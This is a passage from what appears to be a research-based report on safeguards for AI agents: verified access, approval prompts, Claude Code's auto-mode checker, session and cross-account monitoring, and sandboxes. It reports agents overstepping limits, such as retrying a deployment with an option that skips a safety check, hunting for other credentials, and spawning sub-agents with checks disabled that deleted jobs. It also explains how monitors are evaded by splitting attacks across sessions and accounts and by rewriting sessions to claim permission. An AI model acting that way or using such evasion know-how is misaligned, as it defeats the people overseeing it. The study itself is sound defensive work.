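In the example, the filter still blocks 29,700 legitimate requests. If each person makes one request, about 97% of the people it turns away are honest. Those honest people are likely to include students, freelancers, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and small companies that discover they need access only after a break-in. An established security firm can show contracts and a public record, which a self-taught researcher may not have.

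A provider can admit more of these people by asking for less proof, but it then learns less about them. Although an identity document makes a ban easier to enforce, it doesn't show what a person does for a living. Proof of employment is stronger evidence of that, but it excludes anyone who works alone.

Some facts are also hard to check, and a rule about identity that the provider can't apply can end up blocking everyone. The export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

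Anthropic partly avoids the problem by limiting the product rather than the customer. Pogorelec reports that business customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through a tool called Claude Security even if they are outside the verification programme. The tool scans code for flaws, watches for changes and tracks repairs. Defenders benefit from the stronger model's searches but don't get an open conversation in which they could ask for an exploit. This works for tasks that can be defined in advance, but it would be little use to a penetration tester, who has to improvise.

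#### Stolen and misused accounts

In the example, account theft raises the number of harmful requests that get past the filter from 20 to 200, so blocking unverified users stops 80% of harmful requests rather than 98%. Harm could rise faster than the number of requests, because the attackers most able to steal a verified account are probably also the most capable, and the account gives them the model with the fewest restrictions. Criminals who can take over a company's cloud systems with a single stolen developer token might well gain the company's access to Mythos too.

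Providers therefore have to keep checking after they approve someone. They can require a fresh login, look for sudden changes in how an account behaves, and hold the organisation responsible for what its staff do. An attacker who has to steal an account can also lose it, so each attempt risks more than one made from a new free account. These measures protect better than a one-time check of documents, but they depend on someone noticing when an account's behaviour changes.

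An honest account holder can also use the access against the wrong target. A penetration tester may have permission to attack one company's website but not its supplier's. Verification confirms that the person is a tester, but the permission is in a contract that the filter can't access. Anthropic's accidental break-in during its own evaluation is an extreme case, since the provider knew who was running the test and the agent still attacked a third party. A programme could ask customers to register their authorised targets, but somebody would have to check the list and keep it up to date.

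Verifying users doesn't make prompt injection or overeager actions less likely, because both begin with an honest user. If planted instructions redirect a verified user's agent, the attacker is directing an agent that will write exploits. The security teams that most need looser filters therefore also need stricter limits on what their agents can access.

Verified access offers little protection when the restricted skill is ordinary engineering. It works in penetration testing because few people need the skill and most of them can show why they need it. But nearly every software company needs to copy files and start containers. A provider that required verification for these tasks would have to approve almost all of its business customers, and it could infer very little about a customer's intentions from that approval.

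## Can a person or a second model approve each action?

Subject filters and verified access do little for actions such as copying files and starting containers, but a harness can pause each tool call until the engineer, or a second model acting on the engineer's behalf, approves it. The command names a particular server and file, which the original request may not have done. The engineer often knows who owns the server.

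Both kinds of approval mainly protect users from their own agents. A malicious user would approve the copy onto a stranger's server, and a second model that treats the user's messages as permission will often approve it too.

### Human approval

Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

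In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts, an example of approval fatigue.

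Fatigue during the session explains only part of the result, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even at the start. Some may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts, and others may not have understood the commands. They also had little reason to care, because they were in a test environment rather than on their own projects. An engineer working on a live database would presumably be more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

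Still, other research suggests that the problem is real. People searching for something miss it much more often when it is rare. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, this affects trained radiologists and airport screeners and has proved hard to reduce. In two studies of agent approval where harmful requests were common, people did much better than Anthropic's testers:

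- Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, made half of the requests unsafe. People who saw a conventional prompt denied 45% of the unsafe ones.
- Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60% of those seven.

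The tasks differ too much to compare cleanly, but an engineer at work will see harmful actions far less often than the people in either study did.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Yan let some participants set standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. Their rate of blocking overreach was 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who were asked about every action. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, participants approved 133 when asked.

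Reviewers' habits also change over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The agents may have improved over that period, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure code quality directly.

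#### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive person may not have enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems with agents and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a short command that runs a script doesn't show what the script does.

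Hossain and colleagues tested a more informative prompt. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a report from the raw invoices and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine in a conventional prompt. The new prompt repeated the user's restriction and showed what the file was made from.

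People approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 24.2% with the new one. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. A plain chronological log with the same facts lowered the rate to 32.5%, and the remaining difference could be chance. The new prompt also lowered approvals of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8% and doubled the median decision time to 33 seconds. At that speed, 200 approvals take nearly two hours, so an engineer could review a few important actions this way but not every command.

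### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a checker, a classifier that reviews actions before they run. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default for most plans that August. Each tool call goes through these steps:

1. The harness immediately allows actions on a fixed list that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. It also applies the user's own rules, except for rules broad enough to let any code run.
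2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder without consulting the checker, because the user can review and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
3. For nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, the checker gives a fast yes-or-no answer. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the fast check flags the action, the checker examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.
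5. If the checker still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the harness returns the decision to the user.

Most actions pass the fast check and never reach the slow one, so the slow check adds little delay overall. As with the filter on Fable, the slow check can correct the fast check's false alarms but not its misses.

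#### What the checker reads

The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent couldn't talk the checker into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removed the tool results because planted instructions usually enter through files and web pages. If a file contains an instruction to send a credential to an outside address, the checker never reads it, but can still recognise that the user didn't ask for the transfer.

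Anthropic tried other combinations. Including the explanations and results made the checker worse at catching overeager actions. The checker caught the most when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The drawback of this design is that the checker can't determine where the agent got a detail. Suppose the agent looks up the company's servers and then starts the booking service on one of them. The checker is given the command, which includes the server's name, but not the lookup that showed who owned the server, so it can't determine whether the agent found the name in the company's records or guessed it.

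By contrast, OpenAI's reviewer for Codex usually reads tool results. It can also run its own read-only checks, although OpenAI notes that it rarely does.

### The March figures

Anthropic tested the checker on three datasets. The first, 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, measured how often the checker blocked harmless work. The second contained 52 real overeager actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, many of them disguised.

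| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first check had caught. The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about nine of 52 actions. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate among actions like these is about 9% to 30%.

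#### Recognising danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent then overwrites the shared history of that work. The request is related to the action, but it doesn't give permission to destroy anything. The checker can also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

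Anthropic's internal incident log shows how easily an agent can stretch a request. In these cases, adapted from the log, the user had a legitimate goal:

- A user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent selected branches by a pattern in their names and tried to delete them from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine.
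- An agent's login failed partway through a task. It began searching settings and configuration files for other credentials, which someone might have issued for a different purpose.
- A safety check stopped an agent from deploying a program. The agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

Anthropic designed auto mode to block all three, but the examples illustrate its rules and don't measure how reliably it applies them. Anthropic also tried to fix the consent problem by rewriting the checker's instructions, but found no rewrite that did more good than harm.

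According to Anthropic's current *Permission modes* documentation, a user who wants to clear a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent will overwrite. The approval normally covers one action. A user can also forbid something, such as uploading code before a review, and the checker will then block it. But the harness doesn't store that instruction as a rule, so it can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. A user who needs a firm limit has to write a separate rule.

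#### A long task with 200 checks

Even a false positive rate of 0.4% adds up over a long task. If a task needs 200 checks and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is

1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 55%.

This is tolerable because auto mode lets the agent continue after a denial and wrongly blocks an average of only 0.8 actions in a task of this length. The fast check alone would wrongly block about 17, which would be much harder to tolerate.

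A checker tends to repeat its mistakes, so many tasks will probably have no wrong blocks, while a few will quickly reach the limit of three consecutive blocks.

Letting the agent continue after a block also gives it more than one chance to carry out a dangerous plan. If the checker misses 17% of overeager actions and an agent tries three different routes to the same harmful result, the chance that at least one gets through is about 43%, assuming the misses are independent. Anthropic reduces this risk by telling the agent not to work around a block and by calling in the user after three blocks. Similar attempts are also likely to get similar verdicts, which would lower the 43%. Still, the 17% applies to single actions, so a persistent agent could do more harm than one would expect from that figure.

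### An independent stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) published the first independent evaluation of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April. They wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove old files. In each scenario, the agent was allowed to change some things but had to leave similar ones alone. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel old jobs in a range of ticket numbers that included some of a colleague's jobs. An answer key listed the permitted targets.

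The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode blocked 19.0% of those outside the permitted set and wrongly blocked 19.8% of those inside it, so blocking a fifth of all actions at random would have worked about as well. The agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks with auto mode and 29.7% without any approval.

Unscreened file edits caused part of the problem. The agent made 93 of its 253 changes by editing files inside the project, and 51 of those edits exceeded its permission. The project folder contained records of the jobs and stored files, and when the agent couldn't find the proper command for removing something, it often edited the record directly. An edit to ordinary source code is easy to undo, but undoing an edit to a record may come too late if another system acts on it immediately.

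Among the 160 actions it did screen, the checker missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. It was more likely to block commands aimed at production systems, whether or not the user had authorised them.

The 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% are compatible because the two tests use different kinds of actions. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, and each was excessive enough for somebody to object, so they probably leave out subtler cases that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues chose requests where the boundary was hard to find. Neither figure is the miss rate an average engineer should expect, because that rate depends on how often the engineer gives vague instructions for tasks that could affect other people's property.

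#### What the checkers had no way to know

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same 128 tasks to find out why approval fails (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). They tested newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team. Together the agents proposed 143 forbidden actions. For 132 of these, neither the user's request nor the results of earlier tool calls contained the rule that forbade the action. Under the answer key, for example, an agent should delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the checker.

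The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Forbidden actions missed: original request | Missed: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Blocked: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
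| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, though the change in Codex's wrong blocks could be due to chance. The added sentence gave a fact that distinguished the two groups of actions.

Replacing the checker with a stronger model from the same company did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many forbidden actions as before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to perform the reasoned check, and the harness treats a refusal as a block. On another set of tasks, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

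Tool results helped checkers much more once the user had stated the limits. In a test shared by nine models, checkers that read only the commands missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations even with the limits stated, because a cancellation command contained a job number but not the owner's name. When the checkers could also read the result of the earlier lookup, they missed 4%. Removing tool results, as Anthropic does, therefore measurably reduces what a checker catches. But Yang and colleagues didn't plant instructions in those results, so their test doesn't show how much protection a checker would lose by reading them.

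A checker can also approve actions that it has rated as poorly authorised. In one test, Codex's checker gave 30 medium-risk actions that rating but approved 16 of them, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible.

The clearest benefit came from telling the agents the limits, before any checker was involved. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with this information, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. This is encouraging, but the researchers took the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. A busy engineer would often leave something out.

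### The August tests

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the commands that the 1,053 testers had seen, while the testers blocked 143. Auto mode's performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

The test favoured the checker in one respect, because the commands were clearly dangerous and catching them took attention more than knowledge of the project. An engineer has a bigger advantage over the checker when a command looks ordinary but names a server that only the engineer knows belongs to someone else.

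Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to defeat auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the checker more context, including whether a repository (a store for a project's code) was public. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Apollo had not shared with Anthropic. Among these, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

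Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In a Trajectory Labs test of prompt injection, none of the 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result gives little evidence about the checker, because recent Claude models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% even without permission checks.

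In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that a checker is better than constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. He asks for more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before testing. The helper steals data, but the command to run it looks like normal preparation, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

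### Checking where an upload goes

The harness can look up some missing facts without asking anyone, such as where a code upload is going. Anthropic's auto mode now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the upload runs. The checker can then allow confidential code to go to the team's own repository but block it from going to a public one. It doesn't have to guess the agent's intention, and the agent's explanation can't change what the check finds.

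In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do.

By default, auto mode trusts only the project folder and the upload addresses the user configured before the session. The checker treats any address the agent adds during the session as external. A company can list other trusted repositories, storage and internal services. For the booking service, this list would work much like the server inventory, because customer data sent to an unlisted server would count as leaving the company.

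This works well only if the list is complete. Anthropic notes that uploads to a company's other repositories are a common false alarm until somebody adds those repositories to the list. The checker also treats a repository as private unless it has evidence otherwise, so it may allow uploads to a public one it doesn't recognise. Even a private repository may not belong to the company, but to an employee who is about to leave.

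In auto mode, the checker should never approve sending company data outside, even if such a user asks for it. But the user can switch to another mode or run the command by hand, so this rule protects a company much better against leaks by its employees' agents than against deliberate leaks by the employees themselves.

### Speed and output

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's blog, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic also says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Both figures come from the vendor, and the second isn't from an experiment. Teams that adopted auto mode early may already have been more productive, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure their quality.

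OpenAI reports a similar reduction in prompts for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from use inside the company. The agent could take 9,280 of them within its existing limits. The other 720 would all have interrupted someone without the automatic reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of those denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. In a separate test on artificial examples of overeager actions, the reviewer missed 9.7%.

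Even when blocks are rare, many of them may be mistakes. Gusto, a payroll software company, found at least one denial in about 10% of its sessions and regards this as evidence that auto mode is effective. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with only 26 checks would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block even if the agent never did anything dangerous. When harm is rare, someone has to examine the blocked actions to find out how many were blocked correctly.

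Some users keep manual approval for work where a mistake would do the most harm. One Gusto engineer turns auto mode off when an agent can change live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving car company, and Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, do something similar for actions that affect or contact other people. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. A person who approves five such actions a day is more likely to read them than one who approves 200 routine commands.

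## Can monitoring of whole sessions reveal what single steps hide?

Checking tool calls one at a time works best when a single call is plainly wrong, but an operation built from permitted steps may never include such a call. A session monitor is a program, usually another AI model, that follows everything an agent does in a session and flags steps that look harmful together. Auto mode's checker also reads earlier tool calls, but it only decides whether to allow the next action. An AI company can also look beyond a single session by linking all of an account's sessions or by comparing accounts.

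### What a wider view adds

When an agent moves the booking service, each wider view gives the monitor more to go on:

| What the monitor reads | What it could notice |
|---|---|
| One action | The new server's address and the name of the copied file |
| The session | The agent read the database credential just before contacting an address the user never mentioned |
| The account's history | The user has never used this server before, and has copied three other services to it this week |
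| Many accounts | Twenty unrelated accounts are sending data to the same server |

No level of monitoring shows whether the server's owner agreed to host the service, whether the engineer's manager approved the move, or what happens to the data afterwards. An account's history can provide indirect evidence, since a server the company has used every week for two years probably belongs to the company. But a newly rented server has no history, whether or not the company rented it.

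The limit d on how well a filter can separate harmful from legitimate cases cannot fall when a monitor sees more of a session, because the monitor can always ignore the extra material. Suppose an unusual step, such as contacting a new address, makes up 10% of the steps in harmless sessions and 20% in harmful ones. Then d is 0.1 for a single step but about 0.69 over 50 independent steps. An alarm triggered by eight or more unusual steps would catch 81% of the harmful sessions and flag 12% of the harmless ones.

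Real steps aren't independent, since an engineer setting up a new data centre contacts new addresses all day. If a thief's session matches an honest engineer's from beginning to end, d stays at 0 however long the session lasts.

### Scoring a session as it unfolds

After each message, a typical session monitor uses a model to score how suspicious the session is so far, based on either the full text or a shorter memory of it. When the score reaches a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or passes the session to a person. A lower threshold catches more attacks but gives reviewers more false alarms.

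*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 versions of this method on about 6,200 artificial transcripts. In one part, a user split a harmful job into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. The table gives results for four monitors that ran on the same small model, with thresholds set so that at most 10% of harmless sessions raised an alarm.

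| What the monitor read and judged | Harmful sessions caught | First alarm at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The whole session, judging what the requests add up to | 96% | 17% |
| The whole session, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that a model extracted from the session | 93% | 50% |

Showing the monitor more of the session cut the share of attacks it missed from 22% to between 4% and 7%. The single-message monitor did surprisingly well, which suggests many of the innocent-looking requests led to recognisably harmful actions.

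The last column counts only alarms between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails out the stolen data at message 68, so an alarm at message 71 comes too late. Almost all the alarms outside this window came before it, often during preparation. An early alarm can still stop an attack, so the column understates how much protection the monitors give. But the early alarms also suggest that the monitors may flag engineers whose ordinary work looks like preparation for an attack. The timing figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data.

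Pramod and colleagues also re-tested prompts from a lightweight sequential monitor proposed by Chen and colleagues in 2025. That monitor judges a user's accumulated requests. Two of the prompts caught about 94% and 95% of the split-up attacks but did little better than chance on prompt injection. The harmless sessions in the injection test also contained planted instructions, which the agent ignored, so a monitor that judged the incoming text could hardly distinguish these sessions from attacks. A monitor that read the whole session and judged the agent's action caught 99.7% of the injection attacks.

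A false positive rate of 10% would be unusable for a large provider because harm is so rare that nearly every alarm would be false. Rereading the session also takes a lot of computation. Over a session of 200 messages, a monitor that rereads everything after each message processes 20,100 messages, compared with 200 for one that reads each message once. Reusing earlier computation or keeping only the most suspicious parts of the session reduces this load.

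### Linking sessions and accounts

An attacker can avoid a session monitor by starting a new session for each piece of the work. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested this on nine models with two harmful goals, a phishing kit and a homemade firebomb. On average, the attack succeeded in 18.7% of attempts when one prompt contained all the pieces, 26% when the attacker spread them over one conversation, and 37.4% when each piece had its own session. A few models were no more vulnerable when the pieces were split up.

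To counter such attacks, a provider can keep a record for each user. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. The larger of two models ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 71% of the time, and a random harmful user above a random harmless one 86% of the time. But attackers could drive up false alarms by mixing in many harmless questions.

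Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, instead uses a checklist in which experts list the components of each kind of attack, such as a fake login page and code for sending email. It tracks which components a user has obtained across all sessions and raises an alarm once the user has enough of them. Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks, against 44.6% for a detector that judged each session separately. Its reported scores imply that it also flagged about 4% of harmless users. Adding harmless sessions barely affected its performance, perhaps because much of the harmless material came from ordinary chats, which are easier to distinguish from attacks than the questions Brown and colleagues used.

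A checklist would work badly for routine engineering, because in a normal week many administrators carry out every step involved in copying a program to a stranger's server.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) uses examples closer to this kind of work. In one, an agent audits a system, looks up how a database is organised, reads a settings file, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. Each request is plausible maintenance. Azarafrooz first tested monitors on 26 attacks, then had another model rewrite the suspicious sessions until a judge reading one session at a time accepted them or the model ran out of attempts. The rewrites kept the addresses, file names and tools but presented the work as authorised, for instance as an approved security exercise.

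| Monitor | Original attacks caught | Rewritten attacks caught | False alarms on 14 difficult harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| All sessions in full | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| The 50 most suspicious messages | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The monitor did no better when given every session in full than when shown one session at a time, even though all the text fit within the model's context limit. It still accepted a false claim of permission. With the shorter memory, it made fewer errors of both kinds. The exact rates are uncertain because the test covered few cases and only one model family.

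#### Attacks across many accounts

An attacker can also use a separate account for each piece of an attack. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which an open-weight model planned the operation and passed narrow tasks, worded as ordinary engineering, to GPT-5.2 agents. The planner solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises by itself, but solved 37% to 40% with the agents' help. An ordinary monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

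Their defence works across accounts:

1. A model scores each request for suspicion.
2. The system groups the request with similar ones from all users.
3. When a group has collected enough suspicious requests, or a new one is suspicious enough, another model reads the worst of them together and decides whether to refuse.

When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 to 1, the system caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. At 100 to 1, with wrongful refusals in 1.47% of harmless conversations, the system caught 66% and the ordinary monitor caught 55%. The gain is modest, and a large provider presumably has many more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The system adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests because the second model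 rarely has to run.

The researchers then had six people attack the system for two months. The attackers found that they could scatter related tasks across groups by renaming files or changing vocabulary, and the researchers changed the design in response. The system also caught repeated attempts to trick the model from different accounts, because attackers tended to reuse the same wording. Thefts disguised as service moves would be harder to catch, since the system would probably group them with the work of many honest users who were moving services.

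### What AI companies do

Anthropic used automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team to find the 832 accounts in its study of malicious hacking. It then used the study's results to update its detection of the most dangerous users. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 threat report that it had disrupted every operation it described and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. These are selected cases that Anthropic caught, so they don't show what share of attackers it misses.

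Banning an account may not be enough, because the account may belong to an honest customer whose key was stolen. In one case, criminals stole a company's keys to an AI service and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's 186-page document, describes how Anthropic monitors AI use among its own staff. These monitors work after the fact, and their coverage varies widely:

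- One reads all the model's reasoned responses in common agent harnesses, but not the prompts.
- Another reads both prompts and responses. It covers 25% of the consequential tool calls in common coding harnesses, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools.

About half of the text from agent harnesses reaches the monitor that reads both sides. Software then removes likely false alarms and leaves about 50 sessions a week for researchers to review by hand.

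Sampling at 0.2% can reveal a common problem but will usually miss a rare one. If the system samples requests independently, the monitor has about an 18% chance of seeing any part of a 100-request operation, and it would probably see only one request. According to the blog, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at this rate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded monitoring to most other internal uses of agents built on its frontier models.

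Some agents had no monitoring. One employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. People discovered the problem when one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes it meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

A safeguard can also be off for a long time without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned them off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged.

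### Coding agents set off intruder alarms

Companies also monitor their own computers with tools that look for intruder behaviour, and coding agents now set off these tools' alarms. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts for Intezer, a company that sells software for sorting them. Alerts related to AI rose by 685% between February and June 2026 but made up 0.43% of the total, or about 73,000.

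Intezer classed 94.1% of these alerts as noise, meaning legitimate activity that set off an alarm. In one example, the genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop app triggered a ransomware warning. Another 5.8% were real risks but not attacks. To get a single token, one agent copied every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file. Many other alerts in this group came from agents running with permission prompts turned off.

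Only 0.02% of the alerts, about 15, were real attacks. None of the attacks Intezer confirmed came from a company's own agent, and the genuine attack activity it describes was mostly phishing that used the names of AI companies. The data is therefore weak evidence of how well these tools would catch an agent that someone had turned against its owner.

Intezer has a commercial interest in showing that companies receive too many alerts, and it did the classification itself. The trend is plausible, though, and another security vendor, CrowdStrike, reports something similar. According to CyberScoop's article *CrowdStrike*, AI produces 2.5 signals for every one that a person triggers.

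Fishbein explains why the old alarms have become less informative. Before agents were common, a suspicious command that the computer's user knew nothing about probably came from an intruder. Now it may well come from the user's own agent. Legitimate activity has become more like an attack, so d in the earlier limit has fallen. Companies can adjust their alarms to ignore normal agent behaviour, but this also helps an intruder who behaves like a coding agent.

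### Delay, privacy and blind spots

A monitor that needs evidence from several steps has to let those steps happen first. By a measure close to the worst case, attackers took about 25 harmful steps before the system built by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues caught them, compared with 37 for the ordinary monitor. Detection at that point could interrupt a long espionage campaign, but the booking service's customer data leaves in the second of five steps, and a later alarm can't bring it back. In one breach that Anthropic investigated, criminals took only hours to go from first access to bulk data theft.

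Reviewing flagged sessions takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags 1.47% of them. At ten minutes each, the 147 false alarms would take three people a full workday to review. The company could raise the threshold for flagging or let software close most alerts, as Intezer's does, but it would then miss more attacks.

Monitoring across sessions also requires storing them. They can contain source code, customer records and credentials, which makes them worth stealing. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who wanted it to keep nothing. It argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests, and this is how it caught several attackers who were using compromised accounts or keys. The argument is reasonable, but honest customers bear nearly all of the loss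 of privacy.

AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are getting harder to oversee, so results from older models may overstate what the same monitors would catch today.

Even a perfect record covers only one provider's traffic. An attacker can send each part of a job to a different company, or run an open-weight model on a private machine, where no provider can read the session. In the distributed attack, the open-weight planner held the whole plan, and the monitor could read only the GPT-5.2 agents' narrow tasks. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment details or device, which would help against one person using many accounts at one provider but not against someone using several providers. The stranger could still notice an unexpected container on their server, whichever model the attacker used, but the alert would be mixed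 in with those set off by the stranger's own coding agents.

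## What does a sandbox prevent, and what does it cost?

A session monitor may detect a transfer of the booking service's customer data to a stranger's server only after it has happened. A sandbox can prevent the transfer by limiting which files, machines and networks the agent can reach. The operating system enforces these limits whatever commands the model issues.

### How a sandbox works

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, built a strict sandbox for coding agents from three kinds of restriction that companies commonly use:

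- The agent can write only to its project folder, some temporary folders and the harness's own folders. The rest of the disk is read-only.
- The agent runs as an unprivileged user, meaning an ordinary account that cannot become administrator. It can't install software for the whole machine or change the firewall.
- All network traffic goes through a proxy, a program that forwards requests to other machines. The proxy forwards a request only if the destination is on an egress allow-list, in this case 205 web domains that developers often need. A firewall rejects any traffic that bypasses the proxy.

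Every program the agent starts has the same limits as the agent, so the agent can't avoid them by writing a script. It can't reconfigure the proxy either, because the proxy runs under the administrator's account.

The file restriction in this sandbox stops the agent from changing protected files but not from reading them. To keep a file secret from the agent, a company has to leave it out of the sandbox. Many sandboxes therefore have a separate file system that holds only what the task needs.

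A company can build a sandbox from a container or a virtual machine. A container has its own files and settings but shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and network access. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. If a program in a container exploits a serious flaw in the shared kernel, it can take over the host. In a virtual machine, the same flaw gives it control of only the simulated computer, and it needs another flaw in the simulation software to reach the host. Virtual machines usually start more slowly and use more memory, so containers are convenient for short jobs. Neither stops data from leaving through a connection that the sandbox permits.

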